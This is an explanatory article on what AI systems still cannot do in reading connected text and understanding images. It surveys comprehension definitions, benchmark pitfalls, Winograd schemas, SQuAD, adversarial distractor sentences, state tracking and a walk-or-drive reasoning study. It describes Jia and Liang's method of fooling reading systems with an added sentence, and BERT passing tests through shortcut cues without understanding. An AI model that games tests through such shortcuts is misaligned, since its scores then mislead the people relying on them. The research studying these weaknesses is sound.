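# What AI systems still cannot do in reading connected text and understanding photographs

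## What it means for a machine to comprehend a text or a picture, and how it is tested

Reading comprehension and scene understanding are two of the oldest goals of artificial intelligence research. For years, machines' failures at both were also a standard argument that the field's largest goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), was far off. AGI here means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. According to this argument, AGI needs both abilities, but machines cannot follow connected text (anything longer than a sentence or so) or understand a photographed scene, and they fail even on familiar objects seen from an odd angle. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, used a single photograph to make the argument about pictures in 2012. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, made the argument about reading. In June 2022, Marcus combined the two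 in the Scientific American article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, where he called human-level AI that can understand articles and videos "likely decades away".

The claim covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others. For text, they are linking one sentence to the next, keeping track of a situation as it changes, and using a whole document. For pictures, they are recognising objects in unusual poses, judging orientation and layout, counting and reading detail, and understanding what is going on in a scene. Systems in late 2026 have gained some of these abilities but not others, and on the whole they are weaker with pictures than with text. Research on human cognition independently supports treating the abilities separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on that research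 for Google DeepMind's list of the abilities an AGI should have, which includes object recognition, spatial localisation, counting, scene understanding and reading comprehension as separate items.

### What counts as comprehension

The working definition of comprehension is behavioural: a system comprehends a text or picture to the degree that it can answer new questions about it, infer what it leaves unstated, and notice when something contradicts it.

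*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) uses a short story to show how much comprehension requires. It is raining. Allie arrives, and Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain, and runs straight back in. Any reader can tell where Rover is at the end and why he did not stay outside, without being told that he dislikes getting wet or that a roof keeps the rain off. If the next sentence described Rover dozing in a dry garden, a reader would object, even though no earlier sentence mentions whether the garden is wet.

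Dunietz and colleagues define the content of a passage as the information it expresses, implies or relies on. For stories, they propose a minimum that a reader should understand: where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. They took these four elements from studies of what human readers attend to. Psychologists call a reader's representation of these elements a situation model, as distinct from a memory of the wording. Dunietz and colleagues present the list only as a lower bound, and it leaves out a story's message and most counting questions. They criticized the designers of existing tests for looking for questions that seemed difficult and so rarely covering what people find obvious, where a machine may misunderstand a story without anyone noticing.

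A reader can also process a sentence without building a situation model. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine at first but means nothing. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) open *What does it mean to understand language?* with this sentence to introduce the difference between shallow and deep understanding. They hypothesize that the brain's language system builds only an approximate meaning from patterns of language use, and that deep understanding requires other brain regions, such as those that handle places, objects and other minds. They name GPT-2, an early language model, as a clear case of shallow processing alone. Their hypothesis is about brains and applies to AI only by analogy, and it leaves open how deeply a much larger model trained in other ways might understand language. The distinction matters for testing because a test that a shallow reader could pass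 is a poor test of comprehension.

Recognition is a narrower ability than comprehension. It means naming a thing correctly, as "dog" or "stop sign", and a system can do this without grasping how the things in front of it relate to each other. Marcus gives the example of a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign in the road until the human driver intervened. By his account, the system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but not the combination. He takes this as a failure to understand what a stop sign is. It might equally have been a failure of recognition, since the sign was off its post. An observer outside the car cannot tell which it was, and most single errors are ambiguous in the same way.

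Retrieval is also different from comprehension. A system that finds the sentence containing the answer may only have matched words. If someone asks when Rover barked, for example, it can look for the sentence with "barked" in it. Dunietz and colleagues observe that people who write test questions without much guidance tend to produce questions that can be answered this way. This kind of loophole is called a shortcut, meaning a regularity in a test that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

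This section treats comprehension as a matter of behaviour, the sense that matters for an argument about when machines will match people at cognitive tasks. It leaves open whether a system is conscious, or understands in some inner sense that its behaviour could not reveal. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers notes in Chinese by following a rule book, and argued that right answers do not prove understanding. Philosophers still dispute this. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has one section on the sceptical case about linguistic understanding and the replies to it, and another on consciousness. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), language research has largely studied understanding as performance on tasks that people believe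 require it. Burnell and colleagues likewise judge what a system can accomplish and stay neutral on how it does so.

### How a model takes in a text and a picture

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

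p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model produces an answer by picking the next token, appending it to the text, and repeating. It learns to answer questions and follow instructions through further training.

A stack of layers turns the incoming vectors into the outgoing probabilities, and attention is the operation in those layers that matters most for comprehension. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give every earlier token and mixes their vectors in those proportions. This allows the vector for "she" in "Allie opened the door because she heard barking" to take up information from "Allie". Attention can connect words at any distance if both fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, but this does not guarantee that the weights will be right over forty pages.

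Because text is cut into tokens, the model receives a vector for each word piece instead of its letters. Burnell and colleagues connect this with the trouble systems have had with spelling. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, mentions models that answered doctoral-level science questions but could not count the r's in "strawberry".

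Each new token takes one pass through the same stack of layers, so a model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of computation. Chain of thought allows more computation by having the model write intermediate text before its answer. Every token of that text adds another pass, and the results stay in the context for later steps to use. If a story has ten people entering and leaving a room, the model can write out who is inside after each move.

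A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Its image encoder is a network that turns pixels into vectors the language model can receive. In the design that Vo describes as popular, the encoder divides the picture into square patches, for instance 16 pixels on a side. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 768 numbers, which the encoder converts into a vector. Attention among the patches then adds information from the rest of the picture to each vector. The language model receives the resulting vectors either as extra tokens alongside the question or through additional attention layers, and it writes its answer token by token as before. Because the language model in this design never works on the pixels themselves, chain of thought cannot recover a detail that the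 encoder has dropped.

### How to read a test score

A test of comprehension, usually called a benchmark, is a fixed set of questions with known answers. On questions with four options, guessing alone would score 25% on average. A system that knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses at the rest scores q + (1 − q)/4, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47%. Even that estimate may be too high, since answer options can contain hints, as Dunietz and colleagues point out. Open questions with short answers remove most of the guessing, but then a person or another model has to judge whether "two dozen" matches "24".

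A machine's score also needs to be compared with how people do on the same questions, and that comparison means little unless we know how the people were chosen and tested. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the test to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine, and reporting the share of them the system outperforms. Few human baselines come close to this standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) repeats the problems found in reviews of these baselines: small convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and no statement of uncertainty. "Human-level" on a benchmark therefore often refers to the performance of a small group that may not represent people in general.

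Some benchmarks use people to filter questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 short questions about images and kept only those that three annotators had each answered correctly on their own. People therefore score 100% by construction, and the paper does not present this as an estimate for the general population. The annotators could also zoom into the original images, while some of the models received resized ones, so people and models were not tested under quite the same conditions.

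The best of the eight models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6% on pass@3, a generous measure that counts a question as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of three tries. Astra's accuracy on a single try could be anywhere from about 22%, if it solved each of those questions exactly once, to 65.6%, if it gave the same answers every time. For anyone who depends on the answers, how often a model gets all three tries right matters more than its pass@3. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each independent try has a pass@3 of 99.9%, but it gets all three tries right only 73% of the time.

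Any published test is at risk of contamination. If the questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training text, a correct answer may come from memory. To guard against this, Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping the test private and having an independent party carry out an audit. Dunietz and colleagues favour fictional stories because a system can find the answers only in the story. Access to the questions can be a problem even without training a model on them. Science News gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI funded its development and had access to its test data while developing a model that then did well on it.

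Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for 60 text benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. They defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

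The count is less reliable than it looks. To keep very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as though it had only √n. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the first and fifth models score 95% and 94%. The index is 0.91, which counts as very high saturation, but it would be almost zero if all 10,000 questions were counted. In the paper's own check using the full n, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index can also be high when the leading models have similarly low scores, which the paper calls stagnation and which is not evidence of mastery. The finding that private tests saturate as much as public ones is based on only four private tests. The paper is still right about the more general point that a saturated benchmark may mean either that models have mastered the task or that the test is no longer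 precise enough to show where they differ.

When models approach a perfect score on a test, designers tend to build its successors only from questions that models still get wrong. Scores on such a failure-selected benchmark do not show how well models handle ordinary questions. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 ordinary questions about photographs, finds that today's models solve 950, and publishes only the other 50. Those models start near zero on the new benchmark. If a later model solves half of the 50 and still solves all the others, the benchmark score rises from about 0 to 50%, while accuracy on the full 1,000 questions rises only from 95% to 97.5%.

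The score also depends on which models' failures were used to select the questions. A model that also missed 50 of the original 1,000, but a different 50, would score 100% on the new test despite being no better in general. HumanSightBench is failure-selected because, after the human checks were complete, Su and colleagues removed the items that models had saturated. They state that the scores are not "estimates of everyday error prevalence". Nobody can convert the 65.6% into an ordinary error rate without knowing how many questions were dropped and how the models did on them.

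The 50 questions still matter because a question that three people answered easily and eight models got wrong shows a real difference between people and models. Even infrequent errors can make a system useless, as with a car that misjudges one street scene in twenty. To find out how often such questions come up, researchers need a sample chosen without looking at what models get right.

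## Linking one sentence to the next

Sentences form a text when readers can connect them, but writers leave most of the connections unstated. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, like "the glass" and "it" in "Maya dropped the glass. It broke." A bridging inference ties something new to something the text has already mentioned. In "Maya reached the house. The door was open," readers take the door to be the door of that house. Ellipsis leaves out words that readers have to restore, as in "Maya ordered soup. Tom did too." A causal relation connects "The road was icy" with "The bus slid into a ditch." A temporal relation puts events in order. In "Tom locked the shop. He had counted the money," the counting came first. Words like "because" and "before" make such relations explicit. Without them the relation is implicit, and readers have to infer it from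 background knowledge, such as the fact that vehicles can slide on ice.

If machines could not follow more than a sentence or so, they would fail to make these links even in passages of two or three sentences, not only in long stories with many changes to track.

### The Winograd schema test

One famous test isolates the link between a pronoun and what it refers to. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", English speakers know at once that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", they know just as quickly that "it" is the suitcase. The grammar and the distance from "it" to each noun are the same in both versions. The answer changes because an object fails to fit in a container when the object is too large or the container is too small. A program that always picked the nearer noun would answer "suitcase" both times and be right only in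 the second version.

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed in 2011 to test machines with pairs like this one. The two sentences can differ by no more than a word or two, and people should understand both so easily that they hardly notice the ambiguity. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has a similar pair about councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, tells its history.

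Other conditions block shortcuts. The meaning of a single word must not be enough to resolve the pronoun, which rules out a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were carcinogenic. Common word associations must not reveal the answer, which rules out a sentence about a racing car that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50% on average. People score around 95%.

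For years machines did little better than guess. The only competition, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun questions from existing texts, and the best of the six systems entered scored 58%. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples but did not help with new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) reports that the company Nuance offered $25,000 for a system with near-human accuracy (92–96%) and withdrew the prize in 2018 with nobody close to winning it. On one version of the test that year, systems built on BERT, an early large language model from Google, still could not beat a program that always gave the most common answer. The best score on the standard set of 273 sentences then rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% that November. The successful systems had been trained on large amounts of ordinary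 text and then on Winograd-style questions.

Kocijan and colleagues accept that language models have become very good at working out what pronouns refer to, but deny that this demonstrates common sense, which the test's designers had wanted to measure. One of their reasons is that some of the test sentences were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A system could choose the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs far more than trees. Researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273. A system that solved all 37 and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%, so these known flaws cannot explain a score of 90%.

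A better reason comes from experiments in which researchers changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring, and the scores of existing models fell significantly. Scoring each sentence separately is lenient, because a system that gets 90% of sentences right may have solved both halves of only 80% of the pairs. Kocijan and colleagues add that a model might use its knowledge of sizes to resolve a pronoun but fail to use the same knowledge to plan how to pack a suitcase. The schemas also leave out a common kind of pronoun, one that refers to something the sentence never mentions. In "I went to the hospital but they sent me home," the reader has to infer that "they" means the hospital's staff.

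These are good reasons not to treat a high score as proof of common sense, but they do not prove that models lack it. Kocijan and colleagues themselves note that the critical experiments tested models trained specifically on the task, not the later ones that learned from unlabelled text alone.

Attempts to repair the test ran into similar problems. The Allen Institute for AI had crowdworkers write WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 questions, and used an algorithm to filter out patterns that gave away the answers. Models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, and people scored 94%, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* (2020). Davis objected that many of the new sentences were confusing and did not use pronouns the way English speakers do. The gap soon closed, and Kocijan and colleagues report near-human performance on all benchmarks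 of this type. But high-scoring models did not always give stable answers. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites research from 2020 in which changing the tense or gender, or using a synonym, was enough to change the answers of the models of the time.

### SQuAD and the claim that machines read better than people

While the Winograd test still looked hard, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, had already led to headlines about machines reading better than humans. For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. Every answer is therefore an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph, called a span, and a system only has to choose where it starts and ends.

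SQuAD has two scores. Exact match counts the answers that are identical to one a crowdworker gave. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system picks "movement of the monsoon trough", which is not a real reading error. Scoring ignores articles, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 67%, but exact match is zero.

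The human score came from the same comparison. Each test question had answers from at least three crowdworkers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the "human" attempt and the others as the correct answers. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches involved inessential words, as in the monsoon example. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.3% and 91.2% for a revised version of SQuAD.

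In January 2018, systems from three teams beat the human score, and news reports declared that computers were getting better than people at reading. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) concluded that they were not. The human score came from crowdworkers who had about 24 seconds per question and earned about six cents per answer. When asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose the parliament building, which lowered the human score although nobody had misread anything. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, told Full Fact that the human evaluation was a check on the dataset's quality, not on people's abilities.

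The human score measured how well hurried workers agreed about which words to highlight, and it depended on how researchers calculated it. *NewsQA* (2016) puts human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7% by one method, while SQuAD's creators had found 90.5% on part of the data. A system trained on tens of thousands of the workers' answers can also outscore any individual worker without reading better, because it can learn where workers usually start and stop highlighting.

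SQuAD was also a poor test of linking sentences. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of its questions by hand and found that only 13.6% required combining several sentences. Even their simple statistical model, which relied on features such as shared words, picked the sentence with the answer 79.3% of the time.

### One added sentence

If systems mostly match words, a sentence with the right words and the wrong content should fool them. Jia and Liang tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). In one example, the passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang's program changed the names and numbers in the question, replacing Super Bowl XXXIII with Champ Bowl XXXIV and 38 with 37. It then combined the altered question with a false answer of the same type, "Jeff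 Dean", to make a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other workers discarded any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. Jia and Liang added the resulting sentence, about Jeff Dean's jersey number in Champ Bowl XXXIV, to the end of the passage. A leading system that had answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions after adding a distracting sentence to each passage. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In 96.6% of the failures by the four systems they studied most closely, the system took its answer from the added sentence.

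The drop to 36.4% overstates the effect of a single sentence, because the program had up to five versions of each sentence and kept the one that lowered the score most. With one version chosen at random, the sixteen systems averaged about 47%. People's F1 fell from 92.6% to 89.2% in the same condition, so the sentences did not confuse them much.

The systems were also more likely to keep their correct answers when the passage contained a run of words from the question verbatim. Both patterns fit a system that looks for text resembling the question without checking whether it is about the right person or event. To test whether training would help, Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences. Its score on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system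 scored 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and the usual false answers. Later tests were designed to make such shortcuts less useful. SQuAD 2.0, for example, added questions with no answer in the passage, as described in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019).

BERT was much stronger than the systems of 2017, but it too could exploit shortcuts. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* describes a test in which the reader must choose the unstated premise of an argument. To get from "studies have linked smoking to cancer" to "smoking causes cancer", one has to assume that the studies are credible. BERT scored 77%, and people without practice scored 80%. The researchers then found that choosing the premise with "not" in it gave the right answer 61% of the time. After they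 removed such cues, BERT's score fell to 53%, no better than guessing.

Sam Bowman, a linguist who had created a well-known set of language tests, told Quanta Magazine that BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" but did not understand English robustly. A shortcut in one test makes that test's score unreliable, but it does not prove that BERT had learned only tricks or show how the model would do on another task without the shortcut.

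### Marcus and Davis on a children's story

*If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of Marcus and Davis's book *Rebooting AI*, made the fullest case that machines could not read. Its main example comes from *Farmer Boy*, a children's book by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street. His father guesses that it belongs to a Mr. Thompson, so Almanzo finds him and asks if he has lost a wallet. Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. "Is this it?" Almanzo asks. Mr. Thompson snatches the wallet, counts the money twice and says with relief that the boy has not stolen any.

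Marcus and Davis ask five questions about this passage. All of them are easy for people, and each depends on things that the story leaves out:

- Why did Mr. Thompson slap his pocket? People often keep their wallets in their pockets and can feel from the outside whether one is there. Someone who suddenly doubts that he still has something important will check at once.
- Did he know that the wallet was missing before Almanzo spoke? People can drop things without noticing, and his alarm implies that he had assumed it was in his pocket.
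- What does Almanzo mean by "Is this it?" The word "this" refers to the wallet in his hand and "it" to the wallet that Mr. Thompson has lost. Almanzo is asking whether they are the same.
- Who almost lost $1,500? The money in a wallet normally belongs to the wallet's owner, and he "almost" lost it because he got it back.
- Was all the money still there? Mr. Thompson counted it and was relieved, which he would not have been if some had been missing.

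Readers connect the sentences in the story using what they know about pockets, money and worry, and small changes to the story would require different knowledge. Marcus and Davis point out that Mr. Thompson would be less agitated if the wallet belonged to Almanzo's grandmother, and that he would almost certainly have noticed losing his wallet if someone had robbed him at knifepoint. They wrote that no existing AI could reliably answer questions that depend on this kind of knowledge.

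Their direct evidence was thin. In November 2018 they gave the story to a leading model on the Allen Institute's website and asked four simpler questions. It correctly said who owned the wallet and how much money was in it. But it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the wallet, and it wrongly named Mr. Thompson as the person who had found it. These two errors show that the model was unreliable, but four questions to one model can't measure how well machines in general could read.

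They also tried Google's Talk to Books, a tool that searched 100,000 books for sentences similar to a question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty results correctly named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins" and "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. The test demonstrates the difference between retrieval and comprehension well, but it is weak evidence about systems that do more than retrieve.

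Marcus and Davis's stronger argument was that they saw no workable way to supply the necessary knowledge. Earlier researchers, such as Roger Schank at Yale, had tried to write it down, for example as "scripts" for what happens in a restaurant, but there was too much to write. The Winograd results of the same year suggested that models could learn it from ordinary text, since models trained that way did well where hand-written knowledge had failed, at least with pronouns. A current model's answers about Almanzo would not settle the matter, because the passage and the questions have been in print since 2019 and the model may have been trained on them.

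### Short passages in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence about individual links is uneven, and much of it concerns models well behind the best. Ian Porada's doctoral thesis on coreference, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that language models do well on standard tests but often fail when the context changes slightly, in ways people would not be expected to. It also finds that different coreference tests rank models differently, partly because they define coreference differently. The models tested include Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the results do not establish how well today's leading models do.

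*Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025) reports that a small specialised network correctly identified the relation between sentences 89.61% of the time when a word such as "because" marked it, and 67.80% of the time when no word did. The network chose from 15 types in each case, including "no relation" for the unmarked ones. The gap suggests that the network relies heavily on connecting words, but these figures don't show how often a much larger model goes wrong.

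Presupposition is another link that readers make without noticing. "If the museum is open, Ana will bring her brother" takes for granted that Ana has a brother. "If Ana has a brother, she will bring her brother" does not, because the first half raises his existence as a possibility. To see the difference, a reader has to consider how the two halves of each sentence fit together. According to *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026), earlier studies found that models failed to apply what they had learned about presupposition to complex conditionals. Where the models did broadly agree with people, they seemed to rely on shallow patterns.

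More direct evidence on leading models came in early 2026 from requests for practical advice, which are very short passages with an important fact left out. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a question that spread on social media that February. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, since the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

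Li and colleagues wrote 142 questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, points to the wrong choice because of an unstated requirement. Fourteen models averaged 84.2%. They did worst, averaging 61.5%, on questions where an object had to be at the destination, as with the car. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 90% of the time, so small differences in score mean little, but the models' average on these questions was almost 23 points below their overall average.

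To find out why models failed, Li and colleagues tested seven models whose probabilities they could inspect, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A reader who realises that the car has to be at the car wash would say "drive" at any distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning washing the car weakened that preference by a roughly constant amount but did not rule walking out. Six of the models switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. None of the seven was among the most capable models of the time.

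A correct answer is not conclusive either, because a model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash question. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios based on the same principle as Winograd schemas. In each pair, a small edit, such as replacing "couch" with "lamp", removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right choice. They kept only scenarios on which human raters agreed, and they fixed the list before testing any models, so they did not select scenarios based on model failures. Each model answered every version seven times. Its score is the rate at which it makes the required choice when the requirement applies, minus the rate at which it makes the same choice when the requirement is absent. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

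| | Missed the requirement when it applied | Obeyed the requirement when it was absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% | 0.87 |

A model that changes its advice when "lamp" replaces "couch" has connected that word to the choice in the question. The best models did this in most pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot follow more than a sentence. For four of the ten models tested, the margin of error includes the human score, and that score is inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios to keep. Most of these models' remaining errors were overcautious, allowing for a problem that the edit had removed.

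Every scenario sets a tempting cue against a requirement that may or may not apply, so the percentages are not error rates for everyday reading. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested. Still, in both of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, even CORE-100, models often failed to notice that an object had to be at the destination. Changing the instructions did not reliably help. Li and colleagues tried three alternative prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved the score.

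## Keeping track of a changing situation

The sentences in a text can each connect to an earlier one and still not describe a single situation. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) quotes a passage about Anders, a fishmonger in a Danish town, that moves from his fight with another fishmonger to his cousin in prison, his wife's lost bathing cap and her double-parked car. When a story does make sense, readers keep track of who is where, who owns what and who knows what, and they revise this picture as things happen. AI researchers call this ability state tracking.

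### What readers keep from a text

This picture is the reader's situation model, and a 1972 experiment shows how it differs from a memory of the wording. The psychologist John Bransford and two colleagues read people a sentence about three turtles resting on a floating log while a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake, although the change from "them" to "it" is just as small. People remembered the scene better than the words, and only the first sentence describes the same scene with either word, because a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log.

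In Zwaan and Radvansky's account of comprehension, the reader builds a model of each sentence and merges it with the model of everything so far, connecting the two by time, place, cause, goals, and the people and objects involved. In one experiment, people read that John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, they took longer to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if he had taken it off and left it behind, even though the word was equally far back in both versions.

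Human readers do not track everything, however, so matching them does not require perfect tracking. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that people keep track of spatial layout unless asked to.

### Three boxes and five swaps

Suppose a red box holds a key, a blue box holds a coin and a green box holds a ring. Someone then swaps the contents of two boxes, five times in a row.

| Sentence | Red box | Blue box | Green box |
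|---|---|---|---|
| The starting position | key | coin | ring |
| 1. She swaps the contents of red and blue. | coin | key | ring |
| 2. She swaps the contents of blue and green. | coin | ring | key |
| 3. She swaps the contents of red and green. | key | ring | coin |
| 4. She swaps the contents of red and blue. | ring | key | coin |
| 5. She swaps the contents of blue and green. | ring | coin | key |

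The reader has to infer that the key ends up in the green box, because the only sentence that mentions the key puts it in the red box. To use sentence 5, the reader must already know that the key was in the blue box, which depends on sentence 4, and so on back to the start. Every swap moves the key, so leaving out any one changes the answer. Switching the order of the first two swaps also changes the answer, to the red box.

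*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. There is a starting state x and a series of updates δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, and the task is to find

δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(x)) …)

Most stories are easier than the swaps. If Anna puts a key in a drawer and later moves the key to her bag, the last sentence that names the key gives its location, and a reader can ignore the earlier ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates by what a reader has to know to apply them:

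- A fixed value never changes once the text has stated it.
- An overwrite replaces the old value with a new one that the text states, as when Anna moves the key to her bag.
- A relative change depends on the old value, as when someone moves a clock hand forward by five hours.
- A swap depends on the values of two things at once.

### What one pass through a model can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer text adds parallel work, but the number of steps the model can do in sequence depends on the number of layers, which is the same whether the text describes five swaps or five thousand.

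Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, work out the consequences using a branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the circuits needed to solve them. The class TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. The circuit can grow wider with the input, within limits, and its gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that everything a transformer can compute in a single pass falls within TC⁰. A larger class, NC¹, allows the number of stages to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

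A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in one pass. This limit holds if some problems in the complexity class NC¹ lie outside the class TC⁰, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

The three boxes in the table are an easier case. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains that two counts are enough to track three objects. Three objects have six possible arrangements, and an odd number of swaps can lead to only three of them, so counting the five swaps rules out half. A second count, of rotations, identifies the right one. A circuit can do both counts in a constant number of stages. The problem becomes hard at five objects, where no such breakdown into counts exists.

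Even with five objects, a model can track the swaps in fewer stages than there are swaps. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement before working out what is in the boxes, while also combining swaps 3 and 4. It can then combine the results, and each round doubles the stretch of text covered, so a thousand swaps take only ten rounds. The theorem rules out a single model that works for every length, but a model with many layers might handle any sequence a person would want to write.

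Training can produce something like the method of combining rearrangements in pairs. When Li, Guo and Andreas fine-tuned small models on sequences of 100 rearrangements, the models' internal workings fitted this method. Some models also learned first to track whether the number of swaps was odd or even. But the models were reliable only up to about the length they had trained on, and their accuracy fell steeply on longer sequences.

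Merrill and colleagues trained transformers from scratch and found that they needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries its state forward, needed only one layer. The transformers also needed more layers for a problem that belongs to TC⁰, which suggests that training may fail to find a solution even when theory does not rule one out.

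Chain of thought removes the limit on successive steps by letting the model write down what is in each box after every swap and work from the latest line. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-object problem with chain of thought but not without it, if the usual belief about the two classes is true. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a number of written steps proportional to the input's length is enough.

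Transformers can solve still more problems when they write out more intermediate steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a polynomial number of steps lets transformers solve exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with no limit on the number of steps, transformers can carry out any computation.

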